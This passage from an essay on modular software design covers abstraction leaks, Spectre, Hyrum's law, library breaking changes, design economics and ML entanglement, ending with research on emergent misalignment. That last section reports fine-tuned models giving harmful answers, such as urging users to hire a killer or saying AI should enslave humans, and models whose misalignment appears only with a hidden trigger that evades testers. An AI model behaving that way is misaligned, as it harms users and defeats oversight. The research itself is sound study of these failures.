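The loop along the rows uses all eight numbers in a chunk before moving on, so it needs 12.5 million chunks for the 100 million numbers. The loop down the columns uses one number from a chunk and then jumps 80,000 bytes ahead. If the cache has discarded the chunk by the time the loop reaches the next column, the processor has to fetch it again, so the loop needs up to 100 million fetches. The gap can be much wider if the table doesn't fit in memory and is partly on disk. Data then move in pages of typically 4,096 bytes, so the slower loop may load up to 512 times as many pages.

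*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post from the same week, objects that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. When something goes wrong, either the implementation doesn't match the abstraction or somebody chose the wrong one. This is a fair description of the two loops, since the memory returns every number correctly and no contract required it to return them all equally fast. But however we describe the problem, the programmer with the slow loop has to learn about storage order, which is what bothered Spolsky. He thought abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, because they still need to understand the hidden part when it leaks.

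### Spectre

A leak can also expose secret data. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit a gap in the instruction set, the interface between programs and processors. The instruction set specifies what each instruction does to stored values but not how long it takes, which leaves engineers free to make processors faster.

One way they do so is speculative execution. When a program reaches a check whose result isn't ready yet, the processor predicts the result and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor throws away the work and goes back. Suppose that a program holds a list of 16 items and checks that a requested position is within the list before reading it. An attacker who can send requests to this program, and who shares a cache with it, can proceed as follows:

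1. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, where the program keeps a secret byte.
3. The processor predicts success and reads the secret byte. The program's next instruction uses the byte's value, from 0 to 255, to pick an entry from a second table, and the processor copies that entry into the cache.
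4. The check fails, and the processor discards both values. The entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

The processor has followed its instruction set exactly, so a proof that considers only what instructions compute, such as the original proof for seL4, can't rule out this attack. The repairs involved several layers. Browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less precise, compiler writers added instructions that stop speculation at risky checks, and operating-system developers and processor manufacturers also made changes. Some repairs made computers slower.

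### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed the other problem while updating code that many of the company's programs shared. Hyrum's law is that if an interface has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is in the contract.

A change to commons-text, a Java library for handling text, shows how this happens. Monce, Degueule and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*. One of the library's functions splits a text such as "apple,banana" into a list of pieces. Version 1.9 copied the pieces into a new list. In version 1.10, a maintainer simplified this by using a standard Java function that presents the existing pieces as a list without copying them. The list still had the same pieces in the same order, but programs could no longer add to it, and sorting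 it also rearranged the library's own copy.

Java's general description of lists allows lists that don't accept new items, so on a strict reading, users had no guarantee that they could add any. But adding an item worked in version 1.9, and a program that did so would crash after the update. A test that checked only whether the list contained "apple" and "banana" would pass with either version. The library's developers later repaired the function.

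The number of users matters because rare habits add up. Suppose that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of relying on some particular quirk. With N users, the chance that at least one of them relies on it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

This is about 1% for 100 users and 95% for 30,000. The most popular versions of some Java libraries have more than 30,000 client projects each, as Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies.

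The law is too strong if taken literally. The same review cites a finding that other libraries never use 87% of the public methods in Maven, the main collection of Java libraries. *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (2024) found that many permitted ways of using three libraries appeared in none of the tests, documentation samples or client programs it examined. But these findings do little to help a maintainer who can't tell which behaviours are safe to change. Popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones, and Chen and colleagues' review suggests that maintainers may not know which of their methods are popular.

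Labelling something private doesn't stop users from depending on it either. Shaw retells the case of Binns, an engineer responsible for wafer-measuring software at a semiconductor factory. His component collected some data only to improve its own performance. When the manufacturing process changed, he changed the data, and other teams complained because their programs had been reading it. Even fixing bugs caused trouble. If an instrument reads 2 units too high, for example, a client may subtract 2 from every reading without telling Binns. Once he corrects the instrument, the client's figures are 2 units too low.

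Parts of a library that its developers marked as internal are also riskier to use. About 4.8% of client projects in Maven use such parts, according to the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed. Updating a library broke 20.6% of these uses, compared with 11.6% of updates overall.

### Components with hidden requirements

A component can also rely on assumptions about its surroundings that nobody promised would hold. In the early 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build Aesop, a system for producing software design tools. They planned to assemble most of it from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for windows and menus, a system for broadcasting events between tools, and a generator of code for calls between programs. All four were written in C or C++, other projects had used them successfully, and the group had the source code. They expected the work to take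 six months and one person-year. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) report in *Architectural Mismatch* that it took two years and nearly five person-years.

One of the worst problems was that three of the four parts came with their own main control loops, which couldn't run together in one program. Interactive programs usually have such a loop to wait for something to happen, like a mouse click, and then call the code that deals with it. The event system was also written for tools with their own windows, so even tools without any had to load graphics code. The finished prototype took about three minutes to start, and saving a diagram of 20 objects took several minutes at first.

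In contract terms, each part had an unwritten precondition, such as "no other part has a main loop". A program built around that part alone would have satisfied it easily, so the part's developers had no reason to think of it. Testing the parts separately didn't reveal the conflict, which the group found only after combining them.

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) wrote a follow-up, also called *Architectural Mismatch*. By then programmers were reusing thousands of lines of code for every line they wrote, largely because shared standards had settled many of the old conflicts. A developer who writes for a web browser, for instance, doesn't have to work out which component controls the main loop. But the standards help only with software that fits them. Programmers who tried to wrap an old application in a modern interface often had to rewrite almost all of it.

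### How often library updates break programs

Software libraries provide a way to measure how often changes behind an intact interface cause trouble. In *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024), Kong and others examined 1,519 changes that the developers of popular JavaScript packages had labelled as breaking. They found that 68% of these changes altered behaviour without altering the interface. Regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, did not detect 19% of the labelled changes.

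The best figure for the effect on users comes from *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues, 2024), which took 8,086 Java packages whose tests all passed and updated their libraries one at a time. Of 30,548 updates that still compiled, 704 (2.3%) made a test fail because of changed behaviour. Projects have many libraries, so the risk adds up. If failures were independent, a project that updated 50 libraries would have a 69% chance of at least one.

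The true rate is probably higher, because a test can detect only what it checks. In a separate study of 262 Java projects, which Monce and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in libraries. The projects' own tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries the projects used directly and 35% of the faults in libraries they used only indirectly. The rate was also higher in *VulnBump* (2026), a smaller and more recent benchmark of updates that remove security flaws. In it, 10 of 189 supposedly compatible upgrades broke the build or the tests for at least one of three AI agents.

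Some changes cause no visible failure. When the machine-learning library Scikit-Learn changed a default setting, the accuracy of one example program rose from 5% to 82% without any error or warning. A drop in accuracy would also have produced no error or warning.

These studies don't separate cases where a library broke its contract from cases where users relied on behaviour that nobody promised. Doing so would require a full contract for each library, and most libraries don't have one. The figures therefore show how often code breaks even though the interface hasn't changed, but not how much of this is due to Hyrum's law.

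### Making unspecified behaviour unreliable

One countermeasure is to stop users from forming the habit. Programs often keep data in a hash table, which finds items quickly but doesn't guarantee the order in which it lists them. *Hyrum's Law* (2022), a blog post, relays a warning from the book *Software Engineering at Google* that if the order is always the same in practice, users may assume it always will be. To prevent this, the designers of the programming language Go made the listing order of its hash tables, called maps, vary from one run to the next. A program that needs a fixed order is then likely to fail while its author is still testing it.

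GREASE applies this idea to internet protocols. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the options it supports, and the server must ignore any it doesn't recognise. If browsers sent only familiar options for years, a faulty server that rejected unknown ones would work normally until somebody invented a new option. Browsers such as Chrome therefore include meaningless values, reserved for this purpose, in their lists, so that a faulty server fails at once, while its makers can still fix it.

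Designers can vary only the behaviours they think of, however, and some are impractical to vary. Nobody would make a function randomly slow, for example, to stop users from relying on its speed. Users may also come to depend on the variation itself, for instance by taking the first item of a Go map as a random choice. The values reserved for GREASE follow a known pattern, so a careless programmer could write a server that ignores those values but still rejects other unknown ones.

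### Should receivers forgive mistakes?

An older tradition recommends the opposite. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet standards, advised programmers to follow the rules strictly when sending data but be liberal in what they accept. This helped independently written programs communicate when standards were new and often ambiguous. Accepting faulty data also suits individual software companies, since customers will probably blame a browser that refuses to show a faulty page.

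RFC 9413, published by the Internet Architecture Board in 2023, warns about the long-term effects of accepting faulty messages. The sender's programmers may never learn of the fault. More senders then make the same mistake, and anyone who writes a new receiver has to accept it too. Eventually the mistake is part of the protocol, although no standard mentions it. The RFC instead recommends continuing to maintain protocols by clarifying the standards and correcting faulty programs.

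It is easier to be strict early, when there are few faulty senders and their programmers are still around. Strictness is much harder to defend once millions of people own a device that nobody updates. Browsers had tolerated so many errors in web pages for so long that the HTML standard eventually specified how to handle them. New browsers could then follow a written rule instead of copying their competitors' behavior. Accepting unknown options is a separate matter, because the sender has done nothing wrong. GREASE exists to make sure that receivers accept them.

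### Version numbers and compatibility tests

Developers can also use version numbers to warn users about changes. Under a convention called semantic versioning, moving from version 2.3.1 to 3.0.0, a major release, signals that existing programs may break. A minor release, such as 2.4.0, adds features, and a patch, such as 2.3.2, fixes bugs. Neither should break existing programs.

Version numbers do give some indication of risk. In Jayasuriya and colleagues' data, changed behaviour broke tests in 3.5% of major updates, 2.3% of minor updates and 1.6% of patches. A patch is therefore about half as risky as a major release, but it can still break things. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) contrasts two ways of handling this risk. NPM, the main collection of JavaScript packages, installs supposedly compatible updates automatically by default. Maven keeps each library at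 a fixed version, probably because so many Java libraries have broken the versioning convention. A fixed version prevents surprises, but the project misses security repairs until someone updates the library.

Hyrum's law limits how much more reliable version numbers could become. The repair to Binns's instrument was a bug fix by any normal standard, but it still broke programs that had compensated for the bug. If maintainers counted every such change as breaking, almost every release would be a major one, and users would learn nothing from the numbers.

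Developers can test for the changes directly. Monce and colleagues built a tool that records each call a program makes to a library during its tests, along with the result. After an update, the tool reruns the tests and compares the recordings. To evaluate it, they replaced functions in two libraries, one at a time, with code that only returned an empty value or zero. Across 27 client projects, the ordinary tests detected 89% of 158 such replacements, and comparing the recordings detected 96%.

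These were drastic changes to functions that the tests already used, so both figures would probably be lower for subtle changes. The tool also treats every recorded result as part of the contract, so it would flag the new list in commons-text even for a program that only reads the list. Somebody would then have to decide whether the difference matters.

### How much more a programmer has to know

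A leak or a hidden dependency forces programmers to look behind an interface, but they usually don't have to understand everything there. The programmer with the slow loop needs to learn how the language stores tables, but not how transistors work, and can then fix the problem by swapping two lines.

When a library update breaks a project, finding the relevant detail is often harder than fixing the code. In *Who Broke Me?* (2026), Chen, Bi and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an update changed a library's behaviour and broke a Python or JavaScript project. One project, a chat program for choosing a coffee shop, called a function named `sample` to pick three candidates at random. In the library's new version, `sample` returned only one, and picking several required a new function, `sampleSize`. Since this was a major release, the library's developers had changed the contract openly.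 The repair took one line, but six tests had failed and none of the error messages mentioned the library.

In the median case, the old and new versions of the library differed by 115,866 lines, but the failing test used only five of the library's functions. Two inexpensive language models, working as agents without hints, repaired 50% and 60% of the cases. In about two thirds of their failures, the agent never identified the function responsible. The researchers then ran each failing test with both versions of the library, looked for functions whose results differed, and gave the agents the matching part of the library's changes. Success rose to 58% and 67%. Stronger models would probably do better with or without this help.

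Some leaks spread much further. Garlan and colleagues found many parts of Aesop hard to maintain without detailed knowledge of the code the team had imported, and Spectre required changes from browsers down to processors. Both problems came through something that many parts shared, the main loop in Aesop and the cache in Spectre. Engineers can contain a leak through a single function by changing the code that calls it, but a shared resource connects even parts that have no interface with each other.

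## Does modular design pay, and who looks after the whole?

Dividing a system into modules has drawbacks, including slow calls between modules, leaks and broken updates. The best-known economic argument that the benefits are larger comes from *Design Rules*, a book by two Harvard Business School professors, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. They argue that modules are valuable because designers can try new versions of one part without redoing the rest.

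### IBM's gamble

Their example is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Before then, engineers had to design each new computer from the ground up. Its programs generally wouldn't run on other models, so a customer who outgrew a computer often had to rewrite its software. Baldwin and Clark called supporting old programs and machines "a problem of nightmarish proportions", as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000).

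IBM's designers first set rules for the whole family, including a single instruction set and a standard way to connect devices such as disk drives and printers. Teams could then work on different processors and devices in parallel. A customer could replace a small processor with a larger one and keep the same programs and printers.

IBM's plan for the System/360 was risky. O'Reilly's *Case Study*, a chapter of Brooks's book *The Design of Design*, describes the company's boldest decision as dropping further development of all six of its existing product lines. *Fortune* magazine called the project a $5 billion gamble. Shared rules also let competitors build compatible machines and sell them to IBM's customers. The System/360 was a great success, but other firms were soon selling disk and tape drives that plugged into it. The firm that pays for a modular design may therefore collect only part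 of the benefit.

### Choosing parts instead of wholes

A simple calculation shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose that a company can't predict how good a new design will be. An average design is worth $100 million, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $10 million. If the values follow a bell curve and the company tries three complete designs, the best of them will on average be

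3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85

standard deviations better than an average design, so the company can expect about $108.5 million.

Suppose the system consists of ten equal, independent modules. The variances of independent parts (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so each module has a tenth of the system's variance and 1/√10, or about 0.32, of its standard deviation. The company makes three versions of each module and keeps the best. Each choice gains 0.85 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27 of the system's standard deviation, so ten choices gain about 2.7 standard deviations. The company can expect about $126.8 million.

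The thirty module trials, three for each of ten modules, take as much design work as three complete systems. But the versions can combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and picking the best version of each module gives the best combination without building the others. With n modules, the gain from choosing the best version of each is √n times the gain from choosing the best whole system.

This result depends on several assumptions. The system's value must be the sum of its modules' values, and a module version that is best in one combination must be best in every combination. Engineers must be able to judge a module without building the whole system. Three attempts at a module must cost only a tenth as much as three attempts at the system, and dividing the system must cost nothing.

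The advantage can survive some interaction between modules. Suppose that half of the variance comes from how the chosen versions fit together, which nobody can predict from testing them separately. The gain then falls from 2.7 to about 1.9, still more than twice the gain from choosing whole systems. The two methods give equal gains only when these interactions account for 90% of the variance. This calculation assumes that separately chosen parts fit together as well, on average, as parts designed for each other, but Garlan and colleagues' experience with Aesop suggests that they often don't. If dividing the system into modules makes the whole worse by more than 1.8 standard deviations, the company would do better to choose among complete designs.

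Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, include several of these costs. They borrow from the theory of financial options, in which the right to buy something later is worth more when its price varies more. Similarly, experimenting on a module is worth more when the quality of new versions varies widely. The value also depends on the cost of each experiment and on the module's "visibility" to the rest of the system, since changing a highly visible module forces changes elsewhere. Investing in a modular architecture is worthwhile if the total net value of experimenting on its modules exceeds the cost of creating the architecture.

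The method gives managers a clear list of what to estimate, but the estimates are hard to make in advance. The System/360 is a weak test of the theory because it is a single case that people remember for its success.

### Measuring how far a change can spread

Engineers can check how independent the parts of an existing system are by using a design structure matrix. It lists the same parts along the top and down the side, with a mark in row i and column j if part i depends directly on part j. It resembles the matrix for Simon's building, but it usually records only whether a link exists, not how strong it is.

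Suppose that a program has six files, and that file 1 depends on file 2, file 2 on file 3, and so on up to file 6. A change to file 6 may force a change to file 5, then to file 4, and eventually to all six. A change to file 1 affects only itself. The propagation cost is the average share of the system that a change can reach, here

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/36 ≈ 58%.

If files 1 to 5 all depend directly on file 6 instead, the program still has five direct dependencies, but its propagation cost is only 11/36, or about 31%. A single badly placed dependency can undo a lot of careful division. If file 6 in the original chain also depended on file 1, a change to any file could reach every other file, and the propagation cost would be 100%.

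Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread, not how far changes usually spread. For example, it counts most modules in Parnas's index program as exposed to changes in Line Storage, even though Line Storage hides from them how it packs characters.

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, a 2006 paper by Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin, used design structure matrices to compare the operating system Linux with the web browser Mozilla. Volunteers in many places had developed Linux, while the company Netscape had developed the first version of Mozilla before releasing its code publicly. Linux was significantly more modular than this version. Developers then redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, and it surpassed Linux. The paper calls these results exploratory, and two programs are too few to support a general rule, but the redesign shows that developers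 can make a tightly coupled program more modular.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, extended the comparison to five types of software. For each type, they matched an open-source program with a company-developed one of similar size. They used two matches for operating systems because the first, Sun's Solaris, was much larger than Linux.

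| Type of software | Propagation cost, open source | Propagation cost, company |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The number of direct dependencies doesn't explain the pattern. Gnumeric, the open-source spreadsheet, had a higher density of them than its commercial counterpart but less than half the propagation cost. In Solaris, a change to one file could affect, on average, more than 2,400 others.

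The gap has two plausible explanations. Colleagues in one office can easily use each other's code, so links build up, whereas volunteers who never meet create fewer. Alternatively, volunteers may join only projects where they can contribute without understanding everything. Differences between the products could also matter. The study didn't check that the programs in a pair did the same things, and open-source projects often start later and can learn from existing products.

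The commercial managers MacCormack and colleagues worked with almost always thought their own designs were highly modular. They may have been looking at diagrams of the intended design, which don't show indirect dependencies in the code. In *The Architecture of Complex Systems*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak found that 75–80% of the systems they sampled had a tightly linked core. The core's files were often scattered around the system, which made the core hard for an architect to find.

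### Does coupling cause defects?

Finding a tightly coupled core is useful only if the core does harm. Sturtevant's 2013 thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, which MacCormack supervised, examined eight versions of one successful company's software. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in programmers' productivity, three times as many defects for the same amount of code, and a roughly tenfold increase in staff turnover.

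In *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Cai, He and colleagues (2025) studied 1,252 large projects at Google. They calculated each project's propagation cost and the share of programmers' effort that went into new features rather than bug fixes. In projects with higher propagation costs, a larger share of both code changes and coding time went into fixing bugs.

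The evidence is less consistent than this suggests. Cai and colleagues tested 30 pairs of measures and found significant relationships in only five after correcting for the number of tests. A different measure of modularity, the decoupling level, had no significant relationship with maintenance.

None of these figures proves that coupling causes defects. A program that does something difficult may need more connections and also contain more mistakes. A popular program may attract more bug reports while years of hurried additions make its structure worse. Cai and colleagues measured each project's structure only once, so they couldn't see whether the poor structure or the defects came first. They cite a case study in which programmers removed bad dependency structures from a system and then needed significantly less code and time for repairs. That is better evidence, but teams choose when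 to clean up their code and may change other things as well.

The case for a causal link rests partly on a simple mechanism. A programmer who must consider 2,400 files will probably overlook something. It would be surprising if this had no effect, but we can't assume Sturtevant's numbers would hold for another company.

### Conway's law

In 1968, long before these studies, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations." Two teams that seldom talk will probably keep the interface between their modules small, while programmers who share an office can let their modules depend on each other in many ways.

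Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, state the idea more precisely. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, the two should have some tie that helps them coordinate, such as regular conversations, a shared workplace or the same employer. Carol, whose task is independent of both, doesn't need such a tie. At Philips, Jan's compiler depended on Johan's control block, but the two teams coordinated largely through a lunch and a napkin.

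Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. Of those that described how firms and industries organise their work, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis that organisational ties match technical dependencies, 22% partly supported it and 8% didn't support it. Matching the ties to the dependencies may also improve results. MacCormack and colleagues cite a software project that completed tasks faster when communication followed the dependencies in the code, and a car project in which well-matched teams produced better subsystems.

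The results for open collaborative projects, most of which developed software, were quite different. Of the studies of these projects, 56% did not support the hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin's explanation is that digital technology gives people new ways to coordinate. For example, a volunteer can read a stranger's code and test a change against it without speaking to the stranger. This doesn't contradict the comparison of open-source and commercial programs, because a project can produce modular code even if the people who wrote connected files have no direct ties.

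The percentages give small studies the same weight as large ones, and researchers may have been more likely to publish positive results. The percentages also don't show whether managers divided people into teams to suit a design or the design came to reflect teams that already existed.

### When the links change

An organisation that mirrors its product saves effort, because most people can ignore most of the product. But nobody may notice when this way of dividing the product becomes outdated. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied this problem in 1990 among makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on chips. According to MacCormack and colleagues' summary, market leadership changed hands with each new generation of equipment.

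Henderson and Clark blamed architectural innovation, meaning a change in how components fit together. Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans facing competition from portable ones. The blades, motor and controls are familiar, but their sizes and arrangement affect each other in new ways. The company may have excellent experts on each component, but its teams, routines and habits of communication are still suited to making ceiling fans. A better motor would cause far less trouble because it changes only one component.

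Firms can protect themselves by knowing about more than they produce. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt studied aircraft-engine makers, which rely on outside suppliers for engine control systems. The engine makers still kept people who understood these systems. They needed this knowledge because component technologies advance at different speeds, and a new control system may affect the rest of the engine in ways that no existing interface describes.

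Firms like these are called system integrators. Their engineers don't understand every detail of the engine, but they know how its parts affect each other and enough about each part to question its supplier. They can redivide the system when a new component doesn't fit the old division. Someone can be responsible for the whole system without fully understanding it. On the A-7E, the module guide gave every engineer a small part of this overview.

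This knowledge is expensive to maintain because an integrator pays experts in work that it also pays suppliers to do. Colfer and Baldwin conclude that it is probably worthwhile in industries where technology changes quickly. Some systems, such as the internet, have no integrator. The organisations that run the internet share standards, but none of them can order the others to replace IPv4.

### Physical limits and early decisions

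Some products are hard to divide into modules, however well a firm organises its engineers. Daniel Whitney of MIT compared mechanical products with computer chips in *Why Mechanical Design Cannot Be Like VLSI Design* (1996). The parts of a chip mainly exchange signals, which need very little power. Designers can therefore make each part draw so little current that it barely affects the part feeding it, and a circuit that works alone will usually work in a larger chip.

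A jet engine or a car's gearbox has to transmit a lot of power, and some of it becomes heat and vibration, which spread to other parts regardless of the designed interfaces. Engineers also save weight by giving one part several jobs. A car's body, for example, carries loads, keeps out the rain and protects passengers in a crash. Separate parts for each job would be easier to change but would make the car heavier. The difference from computing is one of degree, since the parts of a modern chip also heat one another, but it explains why the success of modules in computing may not carry over to other kinds of engineering.

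Designers can also fix an interface before they know enough. The System/360 used 24-bit memory addresses, which allow for 16 megabytes, a huge amount in 1964. It stored each address in a 32-bit unit and ignored the other eight bits, so programmers began to use those bits for their own data. When customers needed more memory, IBM couldn't use the spare bits for addresses without breaking old programs. Those programs depended on the same shared rules that had made processors easy to replace, so the rules were hard to change. In the early 1980s, IBM introduced 31-bit addresses and kept the 24-bit mode alongside them.

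Waiting also keeps teams from working separately, because they must first agree on an interface. The option calculation suggests that an early division is most attractive when designers already know which parts interact, as IBM's did after building several generations of computers. It is much riskier for a new kind of product.

### One module in millions of machines

A good module attracts many users, and they all share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each write their own security software, and each program has a 1% chance of failing seriously each year. In a typical year, about ten companies will have a serious failure. If they all use the same program, and its risk is also 1%, the average is still ten a year, but in most years none fail and about once a century all 1,000 fail together. Airlines and hospitals can cope much more easily with a few failures at a time than with 1,000 at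 once.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update. Shaw reports that it caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals, banks and airlines, with estimated damage of more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike found the flaw within hours, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, which took days. The update contained only configuration data, and the company had last validated a release of the program's code in February. CrowdStrike's software ran in the Windows kernel, where an error could crash the whole computer.

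Sharing a module also has advantages, since its makers can test it more thoroughly and one fix can serve all its users. The developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, need to fix a flaw only once, although the operator of each affected website still has to install the fix.

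## What changes when a component is learned from data?

The bank's account module can have a contract because somebody can state exactly what a withdrawal should do. For a module that finds pedestrians in photographs, a programmer could write the postcondition "the answer is yes if the photograph shows a pedestrian", but couldn't turn "shows a pedestrian" into a rule about the brightness of millions of pixels. People in raincoats, people pushing prams and people half behind a van share no simple pattern of pixels.

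To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect photographs, pay people to mark the pedestrians, and train a network to reproduce the marks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes such training examples as the component's specification and says that it will always be incomplete. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns. A million examples would cover about one in 10²⁴ of them. For the rest, engineers have to assume that the network will give similar answers for similar pictures.

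Some learned components avoid this problem because an ordinary program can check their answers, as with the AI-written proofs for seL4. No ordinary program can check whether a network has detected pedestrians correctly, and if engineers could write one, they could use it to detect pedestrians instead of the network.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, was the first influential account of what learned components do to modular software. It argued that data influence how such a system behaves, so boundaries in the code no longer contain the effects of a change. If engineers alter one input to a model, its use of all the other inputs may change. Altering the training settings or the choice of examples can have the same effect. The paper summarized this as "Changing Anything Changes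 Everything" and called it entanglement.

A model with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose that a model estimates the temperature of an oven from two sensors, whose errors are independent and average zero. The errors have variances v₁ and v₂. If the model gives the first sensor a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of its estimate is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂.

With enough examples, training finds the weight that makes this as small as possible:

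w = (1/v₁)/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

Each sensor's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its variance. If both variances are 4, both weights are 0.5 and the estimate has a variance of 2. If an engineer replaces the first sensor with one whose variance is 1 and retrains the model, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the variance of the estimate falls to 0.8.

The second sensor hasn't changed, but it now has less than half its former influence on the estimate. The system also responds differently to faults. If the first sensor reads 10 degrees too high, the estimate will now be 8 degrees too high instead of 5. Anyone who had tested the oven with faulty sensors would have to test it again.

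Leaving the model alone can also cause trouble. Suppose the old first sensor always read 2 degrees too high. With a weight of 0.5, this would add 1 degree to the estimate, so training would have taught the model to subtract 1. If a technician then corrects the sensor without retraining the model, every estimate will be 1 degree too low, and the average squared error will rise from 2 to 3. Sculley and colleagues warn about this kind of silent improvement to an input. The clients who compensated for bugs in Binns's software had a similar problem, but they had written the corrections themselves, whereas training builds them in without anyone deciding to.

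The changes the slogan describes can be small. In a weighted average of 100 sensors of variance 4, replacing one with a sensor of variance 1 reduces the weight of each of the others by only about 3%. Simon's theory allows for weak links like these. But a neural network is far more complicated than a weighted average, and engineers have no formula for predicting which of its links are weak.

### Models that depend on other models

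Entanglement spreads when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose a delivery company's model predicts journey times well in cities, but its predictions for villages are 10 minutes too low. A second team needs predictions for villages, so it trains a small model that takes the first model's output and learns to add 10 minutes. The first team later improves its model, and its predictions for villages are now only 2 minutes too low. The second model still adds 10 minutes, so its predictions are 8 minutes too high.

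Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. It can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the system worse. They recommend giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

A similar thing can happen when engineers average several models to cancel out their errors. Suppose that two models have errors with a variance of 4 each and no correlation, so their average has a variance of 2. One team reduces its model's variance to 3, but the new model's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the other's. The variance of the average becomes

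(3 + 4 + 2 × 0.3 × √12)/4 ≈ 2.27.

The improved model does better in its own tests but makes the system worse. This violates an assumption Baldwin and Clark made in arguing for modular design, that the best version of a module in one combination would be the best in every combination.

Other teams may also find a model's predictions in a shared file and start using them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems undeclared consumers. This is Hyrum's law again, but the dependencies are harder to find, because a compiler can list the code that calls a function, while few tools in 2015 could trace where data went. Sculley and colleagues mainly proposed restricting access so that nobody could use a model's output without asking.

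Two models can affect each other even when the software doesn't connect them. One might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first model improves, visitors click differently, and their clicks may change the second model's behaviour.

The Google group reported its experience and gave no figures for how often these problems occurred. Its models also did fairly narrow jobs, such as prediction. A language model does thousands of different jobs with a single set of weights, so a change can disturb more jobs.

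### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. If the model's abilities were separate modules, fine-tuning would change only the ability needed for that task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another language model to score the answers for harm and to remove incoherent ones.

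The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions, but the fine-tuned one gave them 20% of the time. It suggested hiring a killer to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told another user that AI should enslave humans. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on other data for comparison:

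| Examples used for fine-tuning | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without comment | Harmful answers 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Nothing similar |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | Nothing similar |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Nothing similar |

The third row is the most informative because the model learned to write the same code as in the first. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference in results comes from the intention the examples imply. A developer who reviewed only the code could not have predicted that difference.

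Training on data other than code can have the same effect. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave harmful answers mainly when a question's format resembled the training examples. Other groups produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

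Testing may not reveal the change. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect, describes models that learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. They were misaligned on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

Still, "changing everything" overstates the effect. In one follow-up experiment that Betley and colleagues discuss, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven. The numbers that the network computed for each question before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

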